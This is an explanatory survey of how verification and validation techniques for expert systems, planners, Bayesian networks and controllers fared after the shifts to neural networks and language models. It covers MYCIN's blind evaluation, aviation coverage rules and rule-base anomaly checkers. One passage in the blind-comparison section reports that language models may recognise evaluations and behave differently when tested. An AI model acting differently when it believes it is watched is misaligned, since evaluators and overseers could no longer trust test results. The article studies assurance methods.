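# Which AI safety and verification techniques survived earlier paradigm shifts

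## The older kinds of AI and how to judge whether a technique survived

Verification and validation of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether an AI system meets its specification and does what its users need. Engineers began this work in the 1970s on programs made of hand-written rules, and they now do it on language models. The dominant way of building AI changed twice in between. From about 2012, developers trained neural networks instead of writing most of a system's knowledge by hand. These networks are large mathematical functions whose numerical weights are adjusted to fit data, and developers usually trained one for each task. From about 2020, they turned to language models, which are general networks trained on text. People use them as assistants and as agents that do work on a computer. How much of the safety work on old systems remains useful when the way of building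 AI changes?

The two dates are conventions. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a written prompt alone. Research on assurance, the work of gaining and showing justified confidence in a system, changed focus at different times. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed publications from 1985 to 2021 and found that knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems, were the focus until the early 1990s, while learning-based systems took over only in the 2010s. If a technique for checking expert systems fell out of use around 2000, during the roughly fifteen-year gap between these periods, the reason may have been fading interest in expert systems rather than the arrival of neural networks.

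### Four older kinds of system

An expert system reasons from if-then rules that its builders took from human experts. The standard example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* prints several of its rules in English. Under one of them, if an organism of uncertain identity is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it belongs to the class Enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN had 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Someone checking the system could show any rule to a doctor or compare it with the others. For an item such as the identity of an organism, the program also stored lists of the rules that used it as a condition and the rules that could change it, so the checker could trace how one conclusion led to another.

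A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a goal. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes one for a robot that moves about and pushes boxes. Each action has a name, a set of preconditions and two lists of effects, the facts to add to the description of the world and the facts to delete from it. When the robot goes from place a to place b, the planner deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". Facts on neither list stay unchanged. This convention saves a great deal of computation, and it also makes the effect lists a place to check for errors. If the person writing the action forgets the deletion, the description puts the robot in two places at once, and the planner will build plans on that error. The action models and the facts around them make up the planner's domain model. *Verification and validation meet planning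 and scheduling* (Orlandini, 2014) notes that correct domain models are hard to construct.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with conditional probabilities, from which a program computes how likely each variable is given the evidence. Charniak's *Bayesian Networks without Tears* (1991) uses the example of a man coming home at night who wonders whether his family is out. The family is out with probability 0.15. When they are out, the outdoor light is on with probability 0.6, and otherwise with probability 0.05. The dog is more likely to be in the yard if the family is out or if the dog has a bowel problem, and a dog in the yard probably barks. Ten numbers specify the whole network, whereas a full table for its five true-or-false variables would need 2⁵ − 1 = 31.

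Suppose the light is on and the man hears no barking. Averaged over where the dog might be, the chance of silence is about 0.368 if the family is out and 0.778 if it is home. The weight is 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.368 for the family being out and 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.778 for it being home. Both are about 0.033, so the probability that the family is out is one half. A checker can redo this calculation by hand and ask the man whether the light is really on six times in ten when the family is out.

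A classical controller keeps a physical system on target through feedback, by measuring the system's state, comparing it with the desired state and acting on the difference. Few people would call a thermostat AI, but engineers developed some of the firmest guarantees in automation for controllers, and learned networks now do some of the same control work. In the simplest model of a thermostat, the gap x between the actual and the desired temperature obeys dx/dt = −kx. The solution, x(t) = x(0)·exp(−kt), shrinks towards zero whenever k is positive, so we can prove from the equation alone that the room approaches its target from any starting temperature. Real heaters and sensors respond with a delay, which is why, as Åström and Murray (2006) explain, a good thermostat turns the heater off slightly before the room reaches the target. Badly applied feedback can make a system oscillate or move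 ever further from its target. The proof holds for a real building only as far as the equation describes how that building behaves.

### Readable parts and learned weights

A person can read rules, action models, probability tables and equations, and a program can process them. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a further advantage of model-based systems: "the high-level description is the system". An interpreter executes the description directly, so the description cannot become out of date. In ordinary software, a programmer can change the code and forget to update the design document, and checking the document then proves little about the program.

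Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, has a small illustration. A conventional program that converts temperatures contains one instruction for turning Fahrenheit into Celsius and a separate one for the reverse. A knowledge-based program can hold the single equation C = (F − 32) × 5/9 and leave a general reasoning component to solve it in whichever direction the user asks. Someone checking the knowledge has one equation to get right. (The reasoning component needs its own check, and Rushby warns that builders often cut logical corners in it for the sake of speed.)

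Anyone who has a neural network's file can also read all its weights. But training produced those weights, and a single weight does not normally correspond to a symptom, an action or a probability that an expert could correct. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) observes that a deep network is hard to model even if its developers freeze it after training, and harder if it keeps learning, because the checker must then account for future changes as well. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) concludes that before a checker can formally verify a learned component, by mathematical proof or exhaustive search, it needs a symbolic representation of what the component learned.

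Language models are opaque in the same way as single-task networks, but they are much larger and have no fixed task. A network that sorts X-ray images has one kind of input and a short list of possible outputs. A language model can take any text and return any text, and an agent built on one can also run programs, so nobody can list beforehand everything a check should cover. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) reflects this in its framework, which begins with techniques for explaining outputs and tests that find failures without covering every case. It suggests that resource-intensive verification may be necessary only for models that pass those stages.

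### Verification, validation and specification

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification, and validation is checking that it does what its users actually need. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", and *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats these questions. A thermostat that holds a nursery at the specified 15 degrees passes verification but fails validation because the room is too cold. Easterbrook's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation* (2010) gives much the same account, which he first drafted in the 1990s for NASA's software verification facility. It adds that verification will not ensure that a system is useful.

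Writers have never used "verification" and "validation" quite this consistently. Gonzalez and Barr reported in *Validation and verification of intelligent systems* that people in the expert-systems field agreed both were needed, then had to ask what either word meant in concrete terms. Batarseh and colleagues adopt a definition in which validation determines whether a system "satisfies specified requirements". The international standard ISO 9000, as quoted by NIST, the US standards agency, in its framework for managing AI risk, uses nearly the same phrase to define verification, and defines validation by the requirements of a specific intended use. Anyone comparing an expert-system paper from 1990 with a recent one has to look at what the engineers did, because the label may mislead.

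Seshia and colleagues list three inputs to formal verification: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that S should satisfy in E. The verifier reports whether S satisfies Φ in E, and if it doesn't, usually gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. In the traditional successes, S was a circuit or a C program, and engineers could let E include more behaviours than the real environment had without getting too many false alarms. But for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that E should contain.

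Φ, the property to be verified, is no easier to define. Part of the car's software has to tell people from other objects in a camera image, and there is no obvious mathematical statement of what counts as a person. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead of its learned parts. Engineers can write down a property such as "keep at least this distance from any object" without mentioning a neural network.

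The older systems usually lacked good specifications too. Rushby said of requirements and specifications for the AI software of 1988 that "generally there aren't any", so users of a diagnostic program might not notice a failure until a pathologist performed an autopsy or a mechanic stripped down the engine. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods* reports that people who built such systems often had to work with users who could not say what they wanted and experts who could not explain what they knew. Rushby also quotes two engineers, Green and Keyes, on the vicious circle that followed, in which nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because nobody had done it. Engineers who moved to learned networks still lacked a specification, and they also lost the readable description that had partly made up for it.

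### Tools, methods and aims

Whether safety work has survived depends on whether one counts the tool, the method or the aim. Cover, one of the programs in *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems*, a review of workshop papers, is a tool. The computer scientist Alun Preece wrote it to search rule bases for redundancies, conflicts, loops and gaps. Comparing rules with one another to find such defects is a method, which other programs also used. The aim was a system whose knowledge had no contradictions or gaps.

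A count of tools would show an almost total loss, since most of these programs read one format and the format went out of use. A count of aims would show almost total survival. Nobody has stopped wanting AI systems that do not contradict themselves, and the official vocabulary has hardly moved. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, a chapter in a systems engineering handbook, holds that the high-level definitions of the two terms stay the same when a system contains AI, while the approaches have to change. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* announces a NIST scheme that applies the words test, evaluation, verification and validation to language models and agents. Neither count would help someone deciding whether to learn, fund or rely on a technique. The ratings therefore apply to methods, and there are four of them:

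- Intact: the same procedure gives the same kind of assurance on the new systems.
- Adapted: engineers rebuilt the procedure for the new systems, usually with a weaker or different guarantee.
- Confined: engineers still use the technique, but only on the older kind of system or component.
- Lost: engineers no longer use the technique, even if they pursue its aim by other means.

A technique survives intact only if it still provides the same kind of assurance. Menzies and Pecheur arrange verification methods along a line from testing to theorem proving, and methods closer to theorem proving tend to give stronger verdicts and require more expertise. A test covers the cases that someone tried, whereas a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. A method that moves from proof towards testing when it is applied to a new kind of system has therefore not survived intact, even if it keeps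 its name.

A team might check a lift's software by searching every state the program can reach, until the manufacturer replaces the program with a neural network. If the same search still covers every state, the method is intact. If the team has to group states together and accept that some questions stay undecided, the method is adapted. If the team searches only the conventional program that still locks the doors, the method is confined. If the team replaces the search with a thousand test rides, the method is lost, even though the goal is still to make sure the doors never open between floors.

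Each technique receives two ratings, one for the shift to learned networks and one for the shift to language models. Both ratings are relative to how engineers used the technique on the older systems, so a method that they rebuilt for image classifiers and then carried over unchanged to language models counts as adapted both times.

A rating records what happened to a technique but not why, so a technique that was neglected can look the same as one that failed. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey aimed at US defence and intelligence users, found limited work on verifying expert systems as software and very little on applying such techniques to neural networks. A method that nobody has tried on a neural network may still work on one.

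Ratings can also change, because methods mature slowly. Symbolic execution analyses a program by running it on symbols that stand for many inputs at once. According to *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), researchers first applied it to checking software in the mid-1970s, but the underlying technology took three decades to become good enough for realistic programs. An observer in 1990 might well have dismissed it. The shift to language models is only about six years old in 2026, and the newer methods are unsettled too. NIST's *Outline* for a standard on AI testing, part of a project announced in March 2025, leaves specific methods to an appendix, partly because some of them are not yet mature.

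### The seventeen techniques

The ratings cover these techniques:

1. Minimum-competency requirements
2. Structural test coverage
3. Blind comparison with experts
4. Rule-base anomaly checking
5. Model checking
6. Plan validation
7. Automated program proof
8. Lyapunov stability proofs
9. Reachability and barrier certificates
10. Gain and phase margins
11. Backup controllers
12. Sensitivity analysis
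13. Proper scoring rules
14. Evidence-conflict measures
15. Rule-trace explanation
16. Hazard analysis
17. Safety cases

To qualify, a technique had to be in documented use before 2012 on at least one of the four older kinds of system. Some techniques clearly qualify. Menzies and Pecheur (2004) describe NASA teams that ran model checkers on spacecraft software and checked the output of an automatic planner, and they report counts of rule anomalies in working expert systems. Minimum-competency requirements are more doubtful because Rushby presented them in 1988 as a proposal, which he illustrated with an existing army program for loading aircraft. Structural test coverage and hazard analysis came from ordinary software and systems engineering, and Rushby discusses both as methods for conventional programs.

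Another author could reasonably make this choice differently. Rushby's chapter on testing AI systems also covers regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after every change, and structured walk-throughs, in which colleagues read through a system together. The list omits both because they are general habits of software development, though a stricter reading of the same rule would also cast doubt on structural coverage. Grouping also affects the totals. Reachability analysis and barrier certificates share an entry because both show that a system stays out of an unsafe region, while hazard analysis and safety cases have separate entries even though engineers often produce them together. With only seventeen entries, moving one technique changes any percentage by about six points. The list was also drawn up in hindsight, so it probably favours techniques that people still remember.

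## Testing against requirements and human experts

Testing an expert system requires knowing what would count as a failure, but the people who built these systems had rarely written that down. Rushby thought they could write down more than they did. They couldn't list in advance every conclusion a diagnostic program should reach, but they could specify the format of its input and perhaps the worst mistakes its users could tolerate. In 1988 he proposed stating these requirements separately.

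### How well, and how badly, a system may perform

Rushby's service requirements cover whatever does not depend on expertise, such as input and output formats, speed and the explanations a program must offer. He saw no reason for them to be less exact than those for conventional software. He divided competency requirements, which cover the expertise itself, into desired and minimum competency. The desired competency describes how well the program should perform. This description will often be vague, as in his example of a program that diagnoses faults in a machine "at the level of competence of factory experts". The minimum competency defines how badly the program is allowed to perform, and Rushby hoped that engineers could sometimes state it precisely.

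His example is the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), which his own institute, SRI, developed to plan how an army division loads its tanks and helicopters onto transport aircraft. A good plan fits in a lot of equipment, but the best plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. A minimum requirement is much clearer. Crews sometimes drop the equipment by parachute, and the aircraft must stay balanced while they move each item and push it out. A separate program can check this by computing the centre of gravity at every stage of an AALPS plan.

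Suppose an aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and balances at its midpoint. It carries two 10-tonne vehicles, one six metres ahead of the midpoint and one six metres behind. The centre of gravity is the average of the positions, weighted by mass, so it starts at the midpoint. After the crew drops the rear vehicle, it lies (10 × 6)/50 = 1.2 metres ahead of the midpoint. If the limit is one metre, the plan fails, even though the aircraft is balanced before the first drop and after the second. The checking program can detect this from the masses, the positions and the order of unloading, without information about how AALPS found the plan or whether a better one exists.

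Rushby expected guarantees of this kind, more than evidence of how well AI software usually performed, to decide whether anyone would use it for serious work. His proposal had little direct effect. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, describes how a team from IBM and NASA tried to introduce it on two projects in the early 1990s. One was a program that helped flight controllers spot electrical failures aboard the Space Shuttle. Its developers drafted a requirements document, but they had not begun formal testing when the team left, and they did not follow the approach as closely as the team had hoped. The other involved prototypes for the planned space station Freedom. These were supposed to demonstrate minimum competency before going into operation, but none got that far, partly because the station's design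 had changed. The flight controllers were often expert, developer and user in one, and they regarded requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend".

Minimum-competency requirements survived the shift to learned networks intact. This rating is based more on how the check works than on a record of its use. A program that computes a loading plan's centre of gravity gives the same result whether rules or a neural network produced the plan. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the distance a car must keep, not what its vision network should see. This is effectively a minimum-competency requirement, though they don't call it that.

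For language models, the rating is "adapted." An ordinary program can still check output that has a fixed format, such as a loading plan. But most of the minimum requirements developers set for these models concern free text, for example that a model must not give dangerous medical advice. No simple calculation can determine whether a paragraph complies, so developers rely on human reviewers or other models, and both make mistakes.

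### Experts in place of requirements

*Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997) summarises two surveys of industrial practice from 1991. In the surveys, 52% of systems had no documented requirements, and developers used a prototype as the requirements for 43%. A domain expert checked the knowledge base in 59% of cases. Respondents estimated that 75% of the systems were less accurate than expected and 65% were less accurate than the experts. Users gave these low estimates more often than developers did. French and colleagues, who ran one of the surveys, could not determine whether the systems were poor or the expectations unrealistic.

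Developers in the surveys also reported spending 24% of their effort on verification and validation, which qualifies Green and Keyes's account of a vicious circle of neglect. But without documented requirements, engineers cannot check the design against them, and Tsai and colleagues point out that they can then only check the system against experts or users.

Such a check can fail badly, as it did with R1, a program that configured the components of VAX computers. Its builders planned to have 12 experts examine 50 configurations, correct the faults they found, and repeat this with 50 new orders every three weeks. In practice they used only the ten most recent orders in each round and approved the program after five rounds. A year later a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Rushby notes that many of the test orders were trivial and that the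 evaluators disagreed about how to do the configurations.

A high score may also say little about the system. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, give the example of a program that predicts bankruptcy. Between 95% and 98% of American firms survive any given year, so a program that calls every firm sound will be right at least 95% of the time without finding a single failure. To correct for agreement that would arise by chance, they recommend a statistic called kappa:

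κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between system and expert, and Pₑ is the rate we would expect if each kept its own mix of answers but assigned them to cases at random. In their example, a system and an expert sort 20 cases into three categories and agree on 13, so Pₒ is 0.65. Both put most cases in the same category, which makes Pₑ 0.4875. Kappa is then only 0.32, which is not significantly different from chance with 20 cases.

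Human experts' judgments may be inaccurate. Rushby cites an experiment in which expert judges predicted the grade averages of students at the University of Oregon. The average correlation between their predictions and the actual grades was 0.37, while a formula that weighted every piece of evidence equally reached 0.60. He suggested running such a formula when testing an expert system, and sending a human expert mainly the cases where the formula and the system disagreed.

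### The blind evaluation of MYCIN

MYCIN's developers first evaluated it with judges who knew they were assessing a computer. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges might have been biased and because they disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second evaluation that hid the source of each answer. The task was to choose drugs for patients with meningitis before the laboratory had identified the cause.

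A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include one to three viral cases and at least one fungal, one tuberculous and one bacterial case. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each patient's history, examination and test results up to the start of treatment, and ran MYCIN unmodified on these summaries. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. All eight could consult any reference book and take as long as they liked. The treatment that the county hospital's doctors had given was the ninth human entry.

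Each of the ten patients had ten prescriptions. The researchers put these into a standard format and a random order and sent them to eight specialists at other institutions who had all published on the management of meningitis. The specialists did not know who had written the prescriptions, or that one prescriber was a computer program. For each patient, each specialist first wrote down a treatment, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

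| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent, out of 80 | Cases with a treatable cause left uncovered, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

Later accounts of the study match its figures but are slightly imprecise. O'Keefe and O'Leary call all ten prescribers "experts", in quotation marks, although one was a student. Rushby writes that the judges found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations "correct", but in the original study they rated them acceptable. MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers taken together, but this does not show that MYCIN was better than that specialist. They conclude that the program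 compared favourably with the Stanford specialists.

The judges' disagreements also limited every score, so a score of 65% does not mean the program was wrong 35% of the time. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

The last column of the table is close to what Rushby would later call a minimum-competency requirement. The drugs a doctor prescribes should at least work against the organism later found to be responsible, and laboratory results can show whether they do without the judges' opinions. But the county hospital's doctors met this standard partly by prescribing broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. The standard doesn't account for the harm of overprescribing, so the researchers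 also needed the judges' opinions.

Ten cases were too few to show how often MYCIN might fail badly, a problem Rushby later noted with small tests of this kind. Yu and colleagues thought a larger set would be impractical because each judge already had 100 prescriptions to rate. They reported that several hundred further cases had confirmed the program's competence, but left open whether doctors would accept its advice and whether patients would benefit.

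### From prescriptions to conversations

O'Keefe and O'Leary considered blind comparison the best validation method for many expert systems, particularly where experts differ and no answer is clearly right. They also wrote that developers normally did it only once, shortly before release, because it takes a lot of experts' time and putting the answers of people and programs into a common form is slow.

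The method does not depend on how a system works inside, and it survived the shift to learned networks intact. Single-task networks often made the comparison easier. When a network and several doctors read the same medical images, researchers can score them all against a biopsy or a separate panel's verdict, without having to judge the quality of a written recommendation.

Language models brought back the need for such judgements. In 2025 Google researchers published a test of AMIE, a language model built for medical consultations. Actors playing patients held text conversations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which, and specialist doctors rated the consultations. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. As in the MYCIN study, the conditions suited the computer, because the doctors had to work by text and normally see and examine their patients.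 OpenAI's GDPval test, also from 2025, applied the same idea to other professions. Experienced professionals compared work by models with work by people in their own occupation, without knowing which was which.

These studies follow the 1979 procedure closely enough to say that blind comparison survived the shift to language models too. Hiding the author is harder, though, because a language model writes pages of prose, and a judge who has read enough of it may recognise the style. Prescriptions are easier to disguise because they are only a few drug names and doses, which look much alike in a standard format.

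A bigger problem arises when a model is more accurate than its judges. Suppose a judge's opinion is right in 80% of cases, and the judge accepts only answers that match it. A model that is always right then scores 80%, while one that always matches the judge's opinion, mistakes included, scores 100%. O'Keefe and O'Leary encountered a small version of this problem with a program for selecting personnel. In several test cases the program disagreed with an expert's earlier decision, and inspection showed that the expert had missed or misread something. The developers could see these mistakes once the disagreement led them to look. If nobody can recognize such mistakes, the ratings measure agreement with the judges rather than quality.

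Testers can get round this by using problems whose answers they already know. Rushby suggested this for programs that diagnose electrical circuits. The tester inserts a fault into a mathematical model of the circuit, gives the program the resulting symptoms and checks whether it finds the fault, so no expert has to be able to solve the problem. The approach works only where someone can build a reliable model or wait for the outcome, which excludes much of what people ask language models to do.

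Blind comparison also assumes that a system behaves in the test as it would in use. MYCIN applied the same rules to test cases and real patients. A language model may infer from a task's wording that it is probably an evaluation, and some models have said so in their reasoning. If a model behaves differently as a result, hiding its identity from the judges will not correct for the difference. The county hospital's prescriptions in the MYCIN study suggest a partial solution, because doctors had written them before anyone planned to grade them. Developers can likewise collect a model's work from ordinary use and have experts rate it afterwards, provided that users agree and the work includes enough rare, serious cases.

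### Structural coverage

Testers can judge an answer by comparing it with those of experts, but they also need to know when they have tested enough. In the 1991 surveys, 63% of respondents named test coverage as a problem. French and colleagues found in follow-up interviews that many of these respondents were unfamiliar with the existing techniques, which came from conventional software. Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal parts that a set of tests exercises.

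Aviation has detailed rules for testing software against its requirements. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the rules in DO-178B, then the main standard for getting airborne software approved in the United States. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests have run. For software at level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A, the most critical, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage.

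Suppose an alarm should sound if sensor A or sensor B detects smoke. A tester tries the program with both sensors on and then with both off, and it responds correctly each time. But a program in which someone typed "and" instead of "or" would also pass these two tests. The level A rule requires the tester to try A alone, B alone and neither, which exposes the mistake. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests under this rule, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, the rule requires at least 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

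Besides showing that testers have been thorough, the measurement can reveal problems. If the tests cover every requirement but some code has still not run, there is a gap in the tests or the requirements, or the code does something nobody asked for. An engineer has to find out which. For the same reason, DO-178B gives no credit for tests written from the code. A tester who works out the expected result from the code tends to accept its errors as correct, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

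Rushby applied the idea to expert systems. He proposed that tests should at least make every rule fire, and that a stricter set should also include cases in which each rule does not fire. How to cover combinations of rules still needed research. He did not think structural coverage was the best guide to finding faults, even in conventional programs. The evidence he had collected on those programs favoured random tests and tests based on the specification.

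Neural networks have no rules or branches of this kind, so researchers looked for something else to count. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which was inspired by code coverage, according to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018). A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and it outputs a number for every input. *RobOT* (2021) defines a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCover, which follows the aviation rule more closely. Its criteria are modelled on condition/decision coverage and look at how neurons in one layer affect those in the next.

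The DeepXplore program takes several networks trained for the same job and an input such as a photograph. It alters the photograph step by step to raise a score that increases when the networks disagree and when more neurons become active. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the photograph by hand. On average, the resulting inputs activated 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen inputs. Retraining networks on the DeepXplore inputs raised their accuracy by up to 3%.

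However, mistakes that all the networks share go unnoticed. Rushby had reported a similar weakness in conventional software, where programmers who write separate versions of a program tend to make some of the same errors.

*DeepXplore* reports a number that resembles code coverage but serves a different purpose. Aviation engineers write tests from requirements and use coverage to find what those tests missed. DeepXplore generates its tests from the network itself, which is close to the practice that DO-178B gives no credit for. A statement that no test has run may be part of a function nobody asked for, but an inactive neuron can't be interpreted this way because no requirement corresponds to it. Whether a neuron counts as inactive also depends on the threshold the tester sets.

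In 2020, researchers at UCLA and elsewhere tested whether covering more neurons helps find more faults, which could still have made neuron coverage useful. They added a reward for neuron activation to existing methods of generating images that fool a network. Higher coverage went with fewer defects found and less natural-looking images. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also argues that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective. By then researchers had proposed many finer measures, such as dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counting how many the tests reach. But these measures don't check a network's behavior against a requirement either. DeepXplore did find inputs on which networks failed, though this was probably more because it compared networks than because it used a coverage score.

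Structural coverage is therefore rated confined at the shift to learned networks. Engineers still measure it on conventional code, including the code around a network. Neuron coverage borrowed the name but lacks the link to requirements that made structural coverage valuable. Someone who counts any rebuilt procedure as a survivor could defend a rating of adapted. The rating is confined again at the shift to language models. A team that builds an agent can check that its tests run every line of the program that passes the model's commands to a computer, but they can't learn from this which commands the model might send.

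## Checking a rule base for contradictions and gaps

Blind comparison and coverage measurement both require running the system. Engineers can also find faults in an expert system without running it, by comparing its rules with one another. A program can do most of this comparison without test cases or an expert to mark the answers. It also doesn't need requirements, which most projects lacked, because a rule base that both recommends and forbids the same drug for the same patient is faulty whatever its users wanted.

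### Four anomalies

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, divide the defects that such a program looks for into four kinds:

- Redundancy: the system would reach the same conclusions without a particular rule.
- Conflict: the system can reach incompatible conclusions from an input that could really occur.
- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point.
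- Deficiency: the system reaches no conclusion from an input that could really occur.

They call these anomalies rather than errors because some are harmless. A rule that professors are graduates is redundant if other rules establish that professors have doctorates and that people with doctorates are graduates. A builder may keep it as a shortcut, but if someone later changes the other rules and forgets the shortcut, the system may contradict itself. Redundancy does more damage in a system like MYCIN, which adds up uncertain evidence, because a duplicated rule makes the system count the same evidence twice.

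### The ONCOCIN checker

The first known checker dates from 1982. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe built it at Stanford for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating cancer patients under experimental protocols, and described it in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. The checker gathers all the rules that determine the same item in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one course of chemotherapy. It lists every condition in these rules and makes a table of all the combinations of the conditions' values. Then it marks the combinations where rules disagree or repeat each other, and those that no rule covers.

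Suppose a program uses three yes-or-no conditions (fever, stiff neck and rash) to decide whether to order a laboratory test. Under rule 1, a patient with a fever and a stiff neck should have the test. Under rule 2, a patient with a fever and no rash should not. The three conditions give 2³ = 8 combinations.

| Fever | Stiff neck | Rash | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Test | – | Covered |
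| Yes | Yes | No | Test | Do not test | Conflict |
| Yes | No | Yes | – | – | Gap |
| Yes | No | No | – | Do not test | Covered |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | – | – | Four gaps |

Each rule looks sensible on its own, but the rules conflict for a patient with a fever, a stiff neck and no rash. They also leave five combinations uncovered. Four of these involve patients without a fever, and the expert may have assumed that such patients don't need the test. The checker can't detect that assumption, so it reports the gaps to the expert, who decides what to do about them.

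Suwa and his colleagues print a real table of the same size for the dose of the drug Cytoxan. The conditions were whether the patient's blood counts were normal, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Among seven rules, the checker found one conflict, one redundancy and two missing rules. It ignored one apparent conflict because ONCOCIN used one of the rules only as a default, when no ordinary rule applied. It could write out each missing rule in English, with a blank for the dose.

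During development, the checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found came from rules filed under the wrong context. In one case it proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense, which led the builders to realise that several of their yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single variable. Suwa and colleagues found that doctors and engineers could read the tables more easily than the separate rules.

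### Longer tables and chains of rules

Every additional yes-or-no condition doubles the length of the table. In general, p conditions with m possible values each give mᵖ combinations. ONCOCIN's tables stayed short because its builders had divided the rules by drug and treatment, but many rule bases had no such divisions. In two examples from Preece and colleagues, over 90% of the rules determined the same item and so belonged in the same table. Another had only 144 rules but 49 conditions with three possible values each, so a full table would need 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³.

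A table of this kind also misses faults that arise when one rule's conclusion becomes another rule's condition. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed that partly addressed this problem. CHECK compared every pair of rules, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n rules, or 124,750 for 500 rules. It also recorded which rules could trigger which others and searched these links for loops, but it looked for conflicts only within pairs of rules.

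EVA, a later Lockheed project, searched for conflicts along whole chains of rules. *Building Validation Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, gives the example of one rule that makes anything new and big expensive and another that makes anything broken and big not expensive. EVA started from the contradiction and worked backwards through the rules to the facts that would produce it, in this case an object that is new, big and broken. It then prompted the developer to say whether such an object could exist. If the answer was no, EVA stored it as a constraint for later checks. Developers could also declare in advance that two conclusions were incompatible, because a program cannot work this out from the words alone.

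Preece's COVER, from Concordia University in Montreal, applied a similar idea to gaps. It works back from each final conclusion to the smallest sets of inputs that would produce it. It then looks for inputs that lead to no conclusion, starting with single conditions and moving on to larger combinations. To limit the search, it skips any combination that contains a smaller one already found to be uncovered, and it combines only conditions that existing rules connect. For the rule base with 49 conditions, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations. Because it relies on existing connections, it can miss a gap that depends on two conditions no rule connects.

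In the worst case, following every chain still takes exponential time. KB-Reducer, a similar program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, took ten hours on 570 rules. But in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems and never came near the worst case, because the chains were short. They suspected that most working systems were like this. If so, the exponential running time was less of an obstacle than it looked.

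### Five comparative studies

In 2001, Preece reviewed the evidence on how well these checkers worked. His review, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, covers five studies. In three of them, researchers planted ("seeded") faults in a rule base so that they would know how many there were to find.

| Study | System | Faults | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 41 rules for chip manufacturing | Seeded | A simple checker found 19–38% of faults, depending on the stage of development at which they were introduced; manual testing found 54–92% |
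| SRI | 100 rules for an aerospace task | Real | A simple checker and manual testing both tried, but without a controlled comparison |
| Concordia | Four real systems from industry and government | Real | COVER found genuine faults in every system |
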